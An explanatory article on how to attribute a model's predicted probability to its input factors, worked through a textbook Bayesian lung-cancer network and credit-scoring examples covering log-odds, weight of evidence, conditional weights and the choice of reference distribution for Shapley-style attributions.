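# Explaining a model's predicted probabilities by the factors that matter

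## What does it mean to say that a factor made a difference to a probability?

A probabilistic model takes a description of one case and returns a *predicted probability*, such as a 24% chance that a patient has lung cancer or an 8% chance that a borrower will default. A *factor* is a piece of that description, such as a test result, an income or a group of related fields. Since the medical expert systems of the 1970s, researchers have worked on methods for finding which factors made a difference to a prediction, and how much. These methods can give different answers for the same patient, partly because "made a difference" has more than one meaning.

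The people who want explanations are mostly those who must act on the probability or live with the result. *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks* (Lacave and Díez, 2002) describes an experiment with MYCIN, an early medical expert system, in which physicians were very reluctant to accept a machine's advice if they did not understand how the machine had reached it. Developers also want explanations, because a model can reach the right diagnosis by a wrong argument, and they can detect the fault only by examining the argument. In lending, the person asking is often an applicant the bank refused. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) says that a good explanation would ideally reflect the actual decision function and come with some means to justify, verify or contest it. A doctor considering a biopsy and an applicant preparing an appeal probably need different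 things from an explanation.

### Probabilities and decisions

A model's predicted probability is separate from the decision based on it. *P²CE* (2026), a paper on finding changes to a case that would reverse its outcome, describes the usual setup. A classifier f approximates P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability of the outcome for a case with factors x, and the decision is "yes" whenever f(x) is at or above a separate threshold τ. Two hospitals can run the same model, get the same 24% for the same patient and make different decisions because they set τ differently.

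The threshold should depend on how bad each kind of mistake is, as *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) recommends. Fernández Alba, Carral and colleagues (2025) explain the arithmetic for thyroid surgery in *External Validation of a Predictive Model for Thyroid Cancer Risk*. A 10% risk means one cancer for every nine harmless nodules, so a surgeon who operates from 10% upwards implicitly treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless operation. In their 455 patients, lowering the threshold from 9.55% to 4.94% without changing the model raised the share of cancers caught from 71% to 81%, but reduced the share of harmless nodules correctly left alone from 82% to 71%.

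By this reasoning, a threshold of 50%, which amounts to picking the likelier answer, suits only cases where both mistakes are equally bad. In cancer referral they are not. Since May 2025, *Suspected cancer* (2015), the referral guideline of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), has recommended referral for symptoms that indicate a 3% or greater probability of oesophageal or stomach cancer. By the same arithmetic, that threshold implies that a missed cancer is about 32 times as harmful as a needless referral.

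The predicted probability is also only an estimate, so an explanation can correctly describe how a model reached a number that is too low. *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* uses p for the risk that the model predicts and q for the patient's true risk, which nobody observes. People can check the model's *calibration* instead: among all the patients to whom it gave about 24%, did about 24 in 100 turn out to have cancer? A model can rank patients well and still fail this check. The thyroid model gave a higher risk to a patient with cancer than to one without in 84% of pairs, but its average prediction was 14.7% when 21.5% of the patients had cancer. Fernández Alba and colleagues call the calibration good, which seems too favorable.

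### The Cancer network

The Cancer model, from Korb and Nicholson's textbook *Bayesian Artificial Intelligence* (2010), has only five variables, so it can be worked through by hand. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) print it with all its numbers in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, a paper on how lay readers respond to explanations of such models. The model is a teaching example, and its figures are not epidemiological estimates.

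Cancer is a *Bayesian network*: a graph of variables joined by arrows that never run in a circle, with a *local table* for each variable. The table gives the variable's probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the variables whose arrows point to it. (Technical papers often call these tables "factors" too, an unlucky clash with the sense above.) Multiplying the right entry from each table gives the probability of any complete combination of values. Here pollution and smoking point to cancer, and cancer points to the X-ray result and to breathlessness, so

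P(pollution, smoking, cancer, X-ray, breathlessness) = P(pollution) × P(smoking) × P(cancer | pollution, smoking) × P(X-ray | cancer) × P(breathlessness | cancer).

Smoking has probability 0.30 and low pollution 0.90. The other tables are these:

| Smoker | Pollution | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | High | 0.05 |
| Yes | Low | 0.03 |
| No | High | 0.02 |
| No | Low | 0.001 |

| Finding | Probability with cancer | Probability without cancer |
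|---|---|---|
| Positive X-ray | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Breathlessness | 0.65 | 0.30 |

That makes ten numbers, which matches the count for Cancer in bnlearn's *Bayesian Network Repository*, a collection of standard test networks. A full table of all 32 combinations would need 31 numbers. The network needs fewer because some arrows are missing. The textbook chapter *9.3 Belief Networks* gives the general rule that each variable is independent of its non-descendants once its parents are known. In Cancer, this means that once we know whether a person has cancer, the X-ray gives no further information about breathlessness. Real networks can be far bigger, and the largest in the repository has 1,041 variables and 80,592 parameters.

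In a population of 100,000 people who fit these tables, 30,000 smoke. Of these smokers, 27,000 live in low pollution and 810 of them have cancer, while 3,000 live in high pollution and 150 of them have cancer. Among the 70,000 non-smokers, 63 people in low pollution and 140 in high pollution have cancer. In total, 1,163 people have cancer, so the probability of cancer for someone we know nothing about is 1.16%. This is the *base rate*, which statisticians also call the prior.

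Then a patient comes in who smokes, is short of breath and has a positive X-ray. Nobody knows how polluted the patient's surroundings are. This route is realistic, since NICE tells doctors to offer an urgent chest X-ray to people of 40 and over who have ever smoked and have unexplained shortness of breath, and to refer them if the X-ray suggests lung cancer. Of the 30,000 smokers, 960 have cancer, or 3.2%. The X-ray is positive for 864 of them and for 5,808 of the 29,040 smokers without cancer, so a positive X-ray raises the probability to 864 / 6,672, or 12.9%. Among the smokers with a positive X-ray, about 562 with cancer and 1,742 without are short of breath, so the predicted probability is 562 / 2,304, or 24.4%.

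In this network, a positive X-ray with nothing else known gives only a 5.0% chance of cancer, because false alarms among the many people without cancer far outnumber the cancers it detects. Many people would guess higher, since the X-ray picks up 90% of cancers and a hurried reader may take that for a 90% chance of cancer. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, note that it is common even among experts in the subject, yet many explanation tools don't show the base rate.

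### Odds and log-odds

If we divide the rise from 1.16% to 24.4% among the findings by subtracting percentages, each finding's share depends on the order in which the doctor learned of them. In the original order, smoking adds 2.0 points, the X-ray 9.7 and breathlessness 11.4, which makes breathlessness look like the most important of the three. If the doctor had learned of the breathlessness first, it would have raised the probability from 1.16% to 2.49%, a gain of 1.3 points.

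Converting probabilities to log-odds removes the problem in this case. The *odds* of an outcome with probability p are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.10 becomes odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.11. The *log-odds* are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 for a probability of 0.5, positive for higher probabilities and negative for lower ones, with no upper or lower limit. Log-odds of L correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

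| What the doctor knows | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.16% | 0.012 | −4.44 |
| The patient smokes | 3.20% | 0.033 | −3.41 |
| ... and has a positive X-ray | 12.9% | 0.149 | −1.91 |
| ... and is breathless | 24.4% | 0.322 | −1.13 |

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, works by multiplying the odds. Breathlessness is 0.65 / 0.30 = 2.17 times as likely with cancer as without, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 2.17 whether the doctor learns of it first or last. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so breathlessness adds 0.77 to the log odds. The amount a factor adds is called its weight of evidence. Smoking adds 1.03 and the X-ray adds 1.50, so breathlessness ranks last by this measure instead of first.

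This simple result depends on the three findings being independent of one another once the cancer status is fixed. Pollution and smoking don't combine as simply. High pollution multiplies a non-smoker's probability of cancer by 20 and a smoker's by less than 2, so how much difference pollution makes depends on whether the person smokes.

### Three senses of relevance

So far, "made a difference" has meant that the factor *changes the probability*, as all three findings do for this patient. Even in this sense, whether a factor makes a difference depends on what else is known. The textbook chapter *9.3 Belief Networks* has a fire-alarm network in which seeing smoke leaves the probability that somebody tampered with the alarm at 2%. But after a report that people are leaving the building, seeing smoke lowers that probability from 40% to 3%.

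A factor may also *change the decision*, meaning that a different value for that factor would move the model's output to the other side of the threshold. Or it may *belong to a sufficient set*, a set of factors that, when fixed, keeps the decision the same whatever values the other factors take. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) similarly divides methods for explaining single predictions into those that look for subsets of factors and those that give factors linear scores; the latter can handle a continuous output.

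The breathless smoker's risk of cancer has risen twenty-one-fold, but with a 50% threshold no finding can change the decision. "No cancer" is the likelier answer in every row of the table, and would still be if the pollution turned out to be high, when the probability of cancer would be 33.9%. No combination of values in the network raises that probability to 50%. The smallest set of findings that is enough to fix the decision is therefore the empty set, and a doctor who asked which findings mattered to the decision would correctly be told that none did.

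If the threshold is lower, changing a single finding can take the probability below it. NICE bases its lung cancer rules on symptoms and X-ray findings and gives no percentage, so the 3% threshold used here comes from its rule for stomach and oesophageal cancer. The patient's probability is 24.4%. Reversing one finding at a time, with pollution still unknown, lowers it to 0.9% if the X-ray is negative and 2.8% if the patient is a non-smoker, both below the threshold, but only to 6.9% if the patient is not breathless.

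| Threshold | Decision | Single findings whose reversal changes it | Smallest sets enough to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No cancer | None | The empty set |
| 3% | Refer | Smoking; X-ray | Smoking with X-ray |
| 2% | Refer | X-ray | Smoking with X-ray; X-ray with breathlessness |

At 3%, breathlessness nearly doubles the probability but makes no difference to the referral in either of the other senses. Those two senses differ in the 2% row. Reversing either smoking or breathlessness alone no longer changes the decision, because the other keeps the patient above the threshold, but each still belongs to a set of factors that is enough for referral. Whether smoking mattered therefore depends on the sense, the threshold, and what the actual value is compared with. If the X-ray result were missing instead of negative, the probability would be 6.7%, and the patient would be referred at the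 3% threshold after all.

### One case, the whole model and the world

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, use a lending example to distinguish explaining one prediction from explaining a whole model. A model uses age, income and the ratio of debt to income, and refuses an applicant whose debts are modest but whose income is too low. Income is a good *local* explanation because the model will most likely also refuse another applicant drawn at random with the same income. A *global* explanation has to do well on average when the applicant being explained is also drawn at random. Income alone may then do badly, since for other people the outcome depends on income and debt together, and the pair would be a better explanation. The same distinction applies to the Cancer network. Pollution has a large effect on the model's predictions for non-smokers, which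 someone auditing the model would want to know, but it has little to do with why this smoker got 24.4%.

A second distinction, between explaining the model and explaining the world, causes more trouble in practice. An attribution is an explanation that gives each factor a number for its contribution. *FADO* (2026), which proposes a method for estimating causal effects from tables of data, distinguishes predictive attribution, which identifies the features a model relies on, from causal attribution, which identifies the features to intervene on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, warns that most attribution methods measure association and become causal only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even more rarely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) points out that talk of "reasons" and "decision factors" naturally leads people to infer causes in the real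 world.

The X-ray is the clearest example of this gap. It adds more to the patient's log-odds than either of the other findings, so it comes first in an explanation of the model's output, but it does not cause cancer. Replacing the film with a clean one would lower the prediction without changing the lung. The arrow from smoking can be read causally, though Babakov and colleagues note that in many networks learned from data the arrows mark only statistical dependence. Even with a causal arrow, the 2.8% that the network returns when smoking is set to "no" is the probability for a different person, a non-smoker with the same film and the same shortness of breath. It is not a forecast for this patient after quitting, since quitting will not remove a tumour that is already there.

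## How much evidence does each factor supply?

In the lung cancer example, smoking added 1.03 to the patient's log-odds, the X-ray 1.50 and breathlessness 0.77. Each of these numbers is a *weight of evidence*. Alan Turing used this quantity during the Second World War to help break the German navy's Enigma cipher. His colleague I. J. Good, a statistician, named it and spent decades arguing for its use.

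There are two equivalent definitions. Let H be the hypothesis that the outcome holds (the patient has cancer), H̄ the hypothesis that it does not, and E the evidence. The weight of evidence is the change in log-odds,

W(H : E) = log O(H | E) − log O(H),

where O stands for odds and the colon reads "provided by". It is also a log likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence is under the two hypotheses:

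W(H : E) = log [ P(E | H) / P(E | H̄) ].

Bayes' rule connects them. It gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E), and likewise P(H̄ | E) = P(E | H̄) P(H̄) / P(E). Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E) and leaves

O(H | E) = [ P(E | H) / P(E | H̄) ] × O(H).

If we divide both sides by O(H) and take logarithms, the left side becomes the change in log-odds and the right side becomes the log likelihood ratio.

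For smoking, the change in log-odds is −3.41 − (−4.44) = 1.03. The same number can be calculated from the likelihoods. Of the 1,163 people with cancer, 960 smoke (82.5%), against 29,040 of the 98,837 without it (29.4%). Smoking is therefore 2.81 times as common among people with cancer, and the natural logarithm of 2.81 is 1.03. The likelihood form is especially useful for medical tests because it doesn't require knowing how common the disease is. If an X-ray picks up 90% of cancers and gives a false alarm in 20% of other people, a positive result has a weight of log(0.90 / 0.20) = 1.50.

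Good's 1985 survey, *Weight of Evidence*, explains why to measure evidence by the logarithm of a ratio rather than by the rise in probability, which is simpler. It derives the formula from a few requirements: the weight should depend only on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, the final probability should depend only on the weight and the initial probability, and the weights of successive pieces of evidence should add up. Only this formula meets all of them, apart from the choice of logarithm base. The survey also shows problems with using the rise in probability. A gain of 0.25 can take a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75 or from 0.75 to certainty, which seems a very different achievement, and the same gain is impossible starting from 0.9.

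Turing measured weights of evidence with logarithms to base 10 and called the unit a *ban*. According to Good, a tenth of a ban, or *deciban*, is about the smallest weight that people can perceive intuitively. Smoking supplies 4.5 decibans, the X-ray 6.5 and breathlessness 3.4.

### When the weights add up

The full calculation for the patient is

−4.44 + 1.03 + 1.50 + 0.77 = −1.13

Adding the unrounded numbers gives log-odds of −1.13, which correspond to a probability of 24.4%. Findings can also count against cancer. A negative X-ray would have a weight of log(0.10 / 0.80) = −2.08, so in this network it is stronger evidence against cancer than a positive X-ray is for it.

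The three findings together supply 3.31 units in favour of cancer, which multiplies the odds by 27, but cancer is still unlikely because the base rate is low. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), a paper on decision aids, describes choosing the hypothesis with the largest total weight. That rule would choose cancer for this patient, but the paper notes that it works only if all hypotheses are equally probable to begin with.

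The sum is exact because the three findings are independent once the cancer status is fixed. For example, among people with cancer, smokers and non-smokers are equally likely to have a positive film, and the same is true among people without cancer. The findings must be independent in both groups for the sum to be exact. The *naive Bayes* classifier treats all factors as independent given the outcome, so its log-odds always equal the prior log-odds plus one weight per factor, and an explanation in weights reproduces its prediction exactly.

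An exact explanation doesn't make the prediction right. Suppose a clerk enters the same X-ray result into the patient's record twice, under two headings. Naive Bayes would add 1.50 twice and report a 59% chance of cancer instead of 24.4%. The weights would still show exactly how the model reached 59%, which could help a developer find the fault. Good (2003), in *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, corrects the double counting by making each weight conditional on the evidence already used, so the second copy gets a weight of zero.

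A correct weight can also mislead in a single case, as it does for the one in five healthy people whose film is positive. Turing proved that evidence favours the truth on average, but individual cases vary widely. Suppose the weights are normally distributed and the evidence favours the truth by an average of 16 decibans (a factor of 40 in the odds). It will then supply less than 4 decibans in one case in six, and in one case in 740 it will favour the wrong hypothesis by a factor of more than 100.

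A fitted model's likelihoods may be wrong, so its log-ratios must meet one more condition to count as weights. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) provides a test for this. A weight of 1.50, for example, should occur 4.5 times as often among people with the outcome as among people without it.

### When the order matters

The contributions of smoking and pollution cannot simply be added. If nothing else is known, smoking increases the log-odds of cancer by 1.03. For someone who lives in high pollution, smoking raises the probability of cancer from 2.9% to 5%, which increases the log-odds by only 0.57.

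Smoking and pollution are independent in the population as a whole, but not among people with cancer. In the population of 100,000, 93% of the 873 people with cancer in low pollution smoke, compared with only 52% of the 290 in high pollution. Once we know that a person has cancer, high pollution offers an alternative explanation and makes smoking less likely. If we ignored this dependence and added the two separate weights, we would give a smoker in high pollution a 7.7% probability of cancer, when the network gives 5%.

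The *chain rule* gives the correct sum for any factors, dependent or not:

W(H : E₁ and E₂) = W(H : E₁) + W(H : E₂ | E₁).

The last term is the weight of E₂ for someone who already knows E₁. With more factors, each weight is conditional on all those before it. The total is the same in every order, but the shares are not, as a smoker in high pollution shows:

| How we count | Smoking | High pollution | Sum |
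|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own | 1.03 | 0.93 | 1.96 |
| Smoking first | 1.03 | 0.47 | 1.50 |
| Pollution first | 0.57 | 0.93 | 1.50 |
| Each as if it came last | 0.57 | 0.47 | 1.03 |

The true total is 1.50. Whichever factor comes first gets the larger share, and nothing in the network determines which order is right. Ten factors can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. One option is to average each factor's share over all of them, which leads to Shapley values.

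### Many classes and many inputs

Good's examples mostly involve two hypotheses and a few pieces of evidence, whereas modern classifiers may choose among thousands of classes using thousands of inputs. Using weight of evidence to explain such models goes back to the 2021 paper by Alvarez-Melis and colleagues and its forerunner, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019). The researchers wanted explanations like the ones people give, which tend to contrast one answer with another and proceed in small steps. A doctor might first explain why an illness is viral rather than bacterial, and then why it is flu rather than another virus.

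Their algorithm follows the same pattern. Given an input and the class that the model predicted, it works like this:

1. Start with the set of all classes.
2. Split the set into a part to keep, which contains the predicted class, and a part to rule out.
3. Compute the prior log-odds of the kept part against the other.
4. Go through the factors in some order and compute the weight of each in favour of the kept part, conditional on the factors before it.
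5. Add up the weights and show them to the user together with the prior log-odds.
6. Drop the classes just ruled out and go back to step 2, until only the predicted class is left.

The split in step 2 can follow natural categories such as viral and bacterial. If there are none, the algorithm looks for the split that the evidence supports most strongly, with a penalty that grows as the number of classes kept gets further from half of those remaining. Each round then removes roughly half of the classes, so 100,000 possible diseases would take only about 17 rounds.

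When an input has very many fields, the method treats groups of them as single factors, such as patches of an image or related symptoms. It can also hide small weights. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest Good's rule of thumb of showing only weights above 2 in size. For the breathless smoker, that rule would hide every finding, because no single weight reaches 2, even though together the findings multiply the odds by 27. The rule is suggested for cases with many factors, but the same problem could occur there.

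Step 4 has two difficulties. One is choosing the order of the factors, which the paper leaves largely open. A designer who knows which factors are independent can use that knowledge to choose the order. Otherwise, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest a random order or sorting by the size of the weights. Two users could therefore get different weights for the same prediction without either making a mistake.

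The other difficulty is that step 4 requires the probability of the inputs given the class, while most classifiers compute only the probability of the class given the inputs. The proposed solution is to fit a second model that estimates the missing probabilities. It is trained on the classifier's predictions instead of the true labels, because the aim is to explain the classifier. The second model has to be fitted only once and can then be used for every later explanation. If the full conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, the fallback is to assume independence, as in naive Bayes, but this brings back the double counting.

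To test the accuracy of weights estimated in this way, the researchers needed a classifier whose true weights they could compute, so they chose a naive Bayes model with normally distributed inputs. They trained it on 1,000 examples, then treated it as a black box and fitted the second model to its outputs on a separate sample of varying size. On ten test cases, they compared the estimated weights with the true ones, both in size and in how they ranked the factors. The estimates improved with more samples and worsened gradually as the number of inputs grew.

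Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that weights can be estimated accurately even in fairly high dimensions. The test seems too easy to support much confidence in practice, though. The classifier and the second model both assumed independence, and in this case the assumption was true of the classifier by construction. The experiment therefore measured the error from having few samples and excluded the error from using the wrong kind of model, as the paper acknowledges. For a neural network with strongly dependent inputs, the second error could well be the larger one. (The paper also tests how stable the weights are under small changes to the input and reports interviews with ten practitioners.)

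*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) lists only a handful of later uses of the idea in explanation. One line of work, which includes *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024), explains how a system infers a person's or robot's goal from observed actions.

### What a factor adds when everything else is known

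Lenders have used weights of evidence in scorecards for a long time, but usually the marginal kind, where a category such as "uses 85% of available credit" gets one fixed value for everybody. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, want a value that fits the individual applicant. They avoid choosing an order by treating every factor as if it came last. The *conditional weight of evidence* of factor j is

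Wⱼ(x) = log-odds of P(Y = 1 | x) − log-odds of P(Y = 1 | x without factor j),

where Y = 1 means that the borrower defaults.

Suppose that applicants with the same record apart from their credit cards default 10% of the time, and that this applicant's card information raises the probability to 20%. The odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25, so the card information supplies log 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence.

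The 10% is an average over the card records that such applicants have, not the risk of somebody with no cards or a zero balance. It also has to be an average of probabilities, not log-odds. If half of the comparable applicants have log-odds of 0 and half have log-odds of 4, the average of the log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 74%, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

Conditional weights change nothing for the breathless smoker, because the three findings are independent given cancer and each has the same weight in any position. In general, however, Sudjianto and Burakov prove that conditional weights can add up to more or less than the total.

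The weight we get by removing a factor is too small when another factor duplicates it. When the clerk enters the X-ray result twice, removing either copy leaves the probability unchanged because the other copy still carries the information. Both copies therefore get a weight of zero, even though the result is worth 1.50. The same thing would happen with a credit record that lists a card's limit, its balance and the percentage used as separate factors, since any two of them determine the third, so the paper treats the three fields as one block.

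The sum can be too large when factors are informative only together. Suppose that two yes-or-no facts are independent and each is true half the time, and that the risk of default is 30% if the two differ and 10% if they match. Learning either fact alone leaves the risk at 20%. When an applicant's facts differ, learning the second one raises the risk from 20% to 30%, a weight of 0.54, whichever fact comes second. Each fact therefore gets a weight of 0.54, and the sum is 1.08, twice the true total.

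A factor can have a conditional weight of zero because it is irrelevant or because another factor carries the same information. A bank that deleted every zero-weight factor at once could therefore lose both copies of the most important one.

How large the problem is in practice depends on how much the factors overlap. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated six blocks of credit information that share common causes, such as financial stress, in a setup that let them compute the true weights numerically. Counting only gaps of more than 0.05, the conditional weights added up to less than the total for 75% to 81% of declined applicants and to more than the total for 15% to 21%.

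The simulation also tests how well the weights can be estimated. This test is harder than the one in the 2021 paper because the blocks depend on one another. It compares two main estimators. The *direct* estimator trains one model on the full record and another on the record without the block, then subtracts their log-odds. The *projection* estimator trains only the full model on actual defaults, then trains a second model to predict the full model's probabilities from the remaining fields, which amounts to averaging over the missing block. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the true weights across applicants, and the errors are root mean squared errors in log-odds units.

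| Block | Spread of true weights | Direct error | Projection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Card limit and balance | 0.51 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Age of credit file | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| New credit applications | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Public record | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Installment debt | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

Projection is more accurate than the direct estimator for every block, partly because its two models tend to make the same errors, which cancel in the subtraction. For late payments and cards, it recovers the weights well, and for true weights above 0.25 in size it gets the sign right at least 99% of the time. For installment debt, it barely beats assigning everyone a weight of zero, and the direct estimator does worse than assigning zero. Readers should probably treat a weight of 0.1 for a single applicant as inconclusive.

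Projection improves most clearly on the traditional scorecard for the age of the credit file. In the simulation, by design, a young file raises the risk for people who use little of their credit and lowers it for people who use a lot. The scorecard has one fixed value per category, so it can't represent this reversal. Where the file's age mattered, the scorecard value had the right sign in 28% of cases, compared with 99% for projection. Real lending data may contain fewer such reversals, so projection's advantage could be smaller there.

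The full model in the simulation was also good, and any errors in that model carry over to the projection estimates. On a real dataset of home-equity borrowers, nobody knows the true weights, so Sudjianto and Burakov could only compare the two estimators with each other. The estimators agreed well on card debt (a correlation of 0.87) and poorly on installment debt (0.35). Both use the same full model, so even good agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

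Another problem is that a lender usually learns who repays only among the people it lent to. If an earlier policy turned away heavy card users, the remaining applicants with otherwise similar records have unusually light card use, so a new applicant's heavy use looks worse by comparison. In the simulation, this selection shifted the true weight of card information by an average of 0.54 for declined applicants, while the average weight was only 0.19.

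## What happens to the probability when a factor is taken away?

A more direct test of whether a factor mattered is to remove it and recompute the probability. For the breathless smoker with a positive X-ray, the Cancer network gives a probability of 24.4%. This falls to 6.7% without the X-ray result, 10.3% without the smoking history, and 12.9% without the breathlessness. The test doesn't require a theory of evidence, though the conditional weight of evidence is one version of it on the log-odds scale.

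Removing a factor is easy in a Bayesian network because the network accepts a record with any field left blank. Most classifiers don't accept blanks. A neural network with 20 inputs needs 20 numbers, so removing one means replacing it with something else, and researchers still disagree about what that should be.

### One factor at a time

Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, worked out a version of the test for any classifier that outputs probabilities. It needs no access to the inside of the model, only the ability to query it:

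1. Record the model's prediction for the case.
2. Replace the factor with each of its possible values in turn, keep everything else the same, and record each prediction.
3. Average these predictions, giving more weight to the more common values.
4. Compare the average with the original prediction.

If the factor is a number, such as age, the method cuts its range into intervals and uses the middle of each one.

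The prediction is 24.4% if the patient's X-ray is positive and 0.9% if it is negative. In the whole population 20.8% of films are positive, so the average is 0.208 × 24.4% + 0.792 × 0.9%, or 5.8%. The network returns a slightly higher 6.7% when the X-ray field is blank, because the weights differ. Breathless smokers have cancer more often than other people, so 24.7% of them have a positive film, and using that weight gives an average of 6.7%. Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko knew that this group-specific weight was the correct one for a missing value, but they used the population weight as an approximation because it is easy to count from the training data.

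They offered three ways to make the comparison in step 4. One is the plain difference in probability. Another is the difference in information, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so that each doubling counts as one bit. The last is the difference in log-odds. Here are all three for the patient, using the network's own answers for the missing findings:

| Finding removed | Probability without it | Drop in probability | Drop in information | Drop in log-odds |
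|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 6.7% | 17.7 points | 1.87 bits | 1.50 |
| Smoking | 10.3% | 14.1 points | 1.24 bits | 1.03 |
| Breathlessness | 12.9% | 11.4 points | 0.91 bits | 0.77 |
| Sum of the three | | 43.2 points | 4.02 bits | 3.31 |
| All three at once | 1.16% | 23.2 points | 4.39 bits | 3.31 |

When there are only two outcomes, the information measure can give the same change a different size depending on which outcome it is calculated for. The X-ray supplies 1.87 bits for cancer but only 0.30 bits against "no cancer". On the log-odds scale, the two values are equal in size and opposite in sign.

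### Drops that don't add up

The three drops in probability sum to 43 points, although the findings together raised the probability by only 23. The sum is larger because the test treats each finding as if the doctor had learned of it last, when the other two have already raised the probability and a further finding adds more points. A doctor would therefore be wrong to read the drops as shares of the 24.4%, though the ranking is still sensible.

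The test can also understate a factor's importance. Suppose a triage model returns 30% for anyone with a positive X-ray or a positive CT scan, and 1% for everyone else. A patient has both. If we take away either result, the other keeps the prediction at 30%, so each gets a score of zero even though together they account for all 29 percentage points. Unlike the result that the clerk entered twice, the X-ray and the scan can disagree in other patients. The overlap is in the model's rule, so cleaning the data would not remove it. Changing to log-odds doesn't help either, because the prediction stays the same when either result is taken away.

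Taking both tests away together would reveal the effect, but nobody knows in advance which pairs to try. The number of subsets also grows quickly, from 8 with three factors to more than a million with 20. Kononenko and Erik Štrumbelj later extended the 2008 method from single factors to subsets, and divided the credit by averaging over every order of the factors, as Shapley values do. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee popularized that approach in 2017 with SHAP. The one-at-a-time test is now mainly of historical interest as a general method of explanation, but anyone using its successors still has to decide what a missing factor means.

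### What stands in for the missing factor

The values that replace a missing factor make up its *reference distribution*. The three main choices are a fixed baseline, values drawn independently of the rest of the case, and values drawn given the rest. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) finds that the last two are by far the most common in practice. Independent draws are often called "marginal" or "interventional", and draws given the rest are often called "conditional" or "observational".

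For the patient, with the opposite finding as the fixed baseline, the choices give these probabilities:

| Finding removed | Fixed baseline | Drawn independently | Drawn given the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.9% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| Smoking | 2.8% | 9.2% | 10.3% |
| Breathlessness | 6.9% | 12.2% | 12.9% |

The findings rank in the same order in all three columns, but only the fixed baseline ever takes the probability below the 3% referral threshold.

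A fixed baseline needs only one extra prediction and gives a concrete comparison, such as this patient against the same patient with a negative X-ray. Its weakness is that somebody has to choose it. A factor that already equals its baseline always gets a score of zero, so if the baseline is a negative X-ray, a patient's negative X-ray scores zero even though it is the strongest single piece of evidence in this network.

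Averaging the model's predictions over many values drawn from the data avoids having to choose a single baseline. When several factors are missing, their values can all come from the same real record, or each can be drawn independently from a different record. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods with professional analysts, reports that the analysts rated independent draws clearest, although these break more of the links between factors.

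Drawing a removed factor's values conditional on the remaining factors is harder, because it requires estimating which values go together. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) finds the training records most similar on the known factors and uses their values for the removed ones. With dozens of known factors, even the most similar record may not be very similar. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes more generally that conditional methods inherit any errors in the estimated distribution.

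Some tree-based models accept a code for "missing". Sudjianto and Burakov warn that using this code to take a factor away need not give the average over the values the factor could have had, because the model follows branches it learned for missing data. For example, people whose lender couldn't find their card records are probably not typical borrowers.

### True to the model or true to the data

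The choice between the two kinds of random draw can matter much more than it does for this patient. One example is removing the duplicate entry for the positive X-ray. The clerk had entered that X-ray twice, which led naive Bayes to return 59%.

If we draw a replacement for the second entry given the rest of the record, it must also be positive because the first entry is positive. The prediction stays at 59%, and the second entry gets no credit. If we draw the replacement independently, 79% of the draws are negative and contradict the first entry. The model returns 3.9% for these contradictory records, so the average prediction falls to 15% and the second entry gets credit for 44 percentage points.

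Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. The second entry adds no information about the patient, but the model relies on it heavily, and a developer would want to find that fault. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) named the two sides of this dispute and argued that neither method is right in general.

Their example for the model side is a refused loan applicant who wants to know what would change the bank's decision. They trained a logistic regression, a model whose log-odds are a weighted sum of the factors, on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the factors by both methods, then replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell far more when they followed the ranking from independent draws than when they followed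 the other ranking.

This test seems too favourable to the winner. In a linear model, independent draws give factor i a contribution of βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is its coefficient, xᵢ the applicant's value and μᵢ the average. Setting the factor to its average removes exactly that amount, so the result was almost certain. The reasoning behind the test is still sound, because changing a factor the model doesn't use can't change its output.

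The problem for the model side is impossible inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that a model never trained on such records can only extrapolate to them. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) treats any attribution built on inputs from outside the data's distribution as invalid. That seems too strong as a general rule, because naive Bayes behaves predictably on a contradictory record, and such a record exposed the double counting. The worry is more serious for a large neural network, since nothing in training determined its output for a combination that never occurs, and the explanation could be largely accidental.

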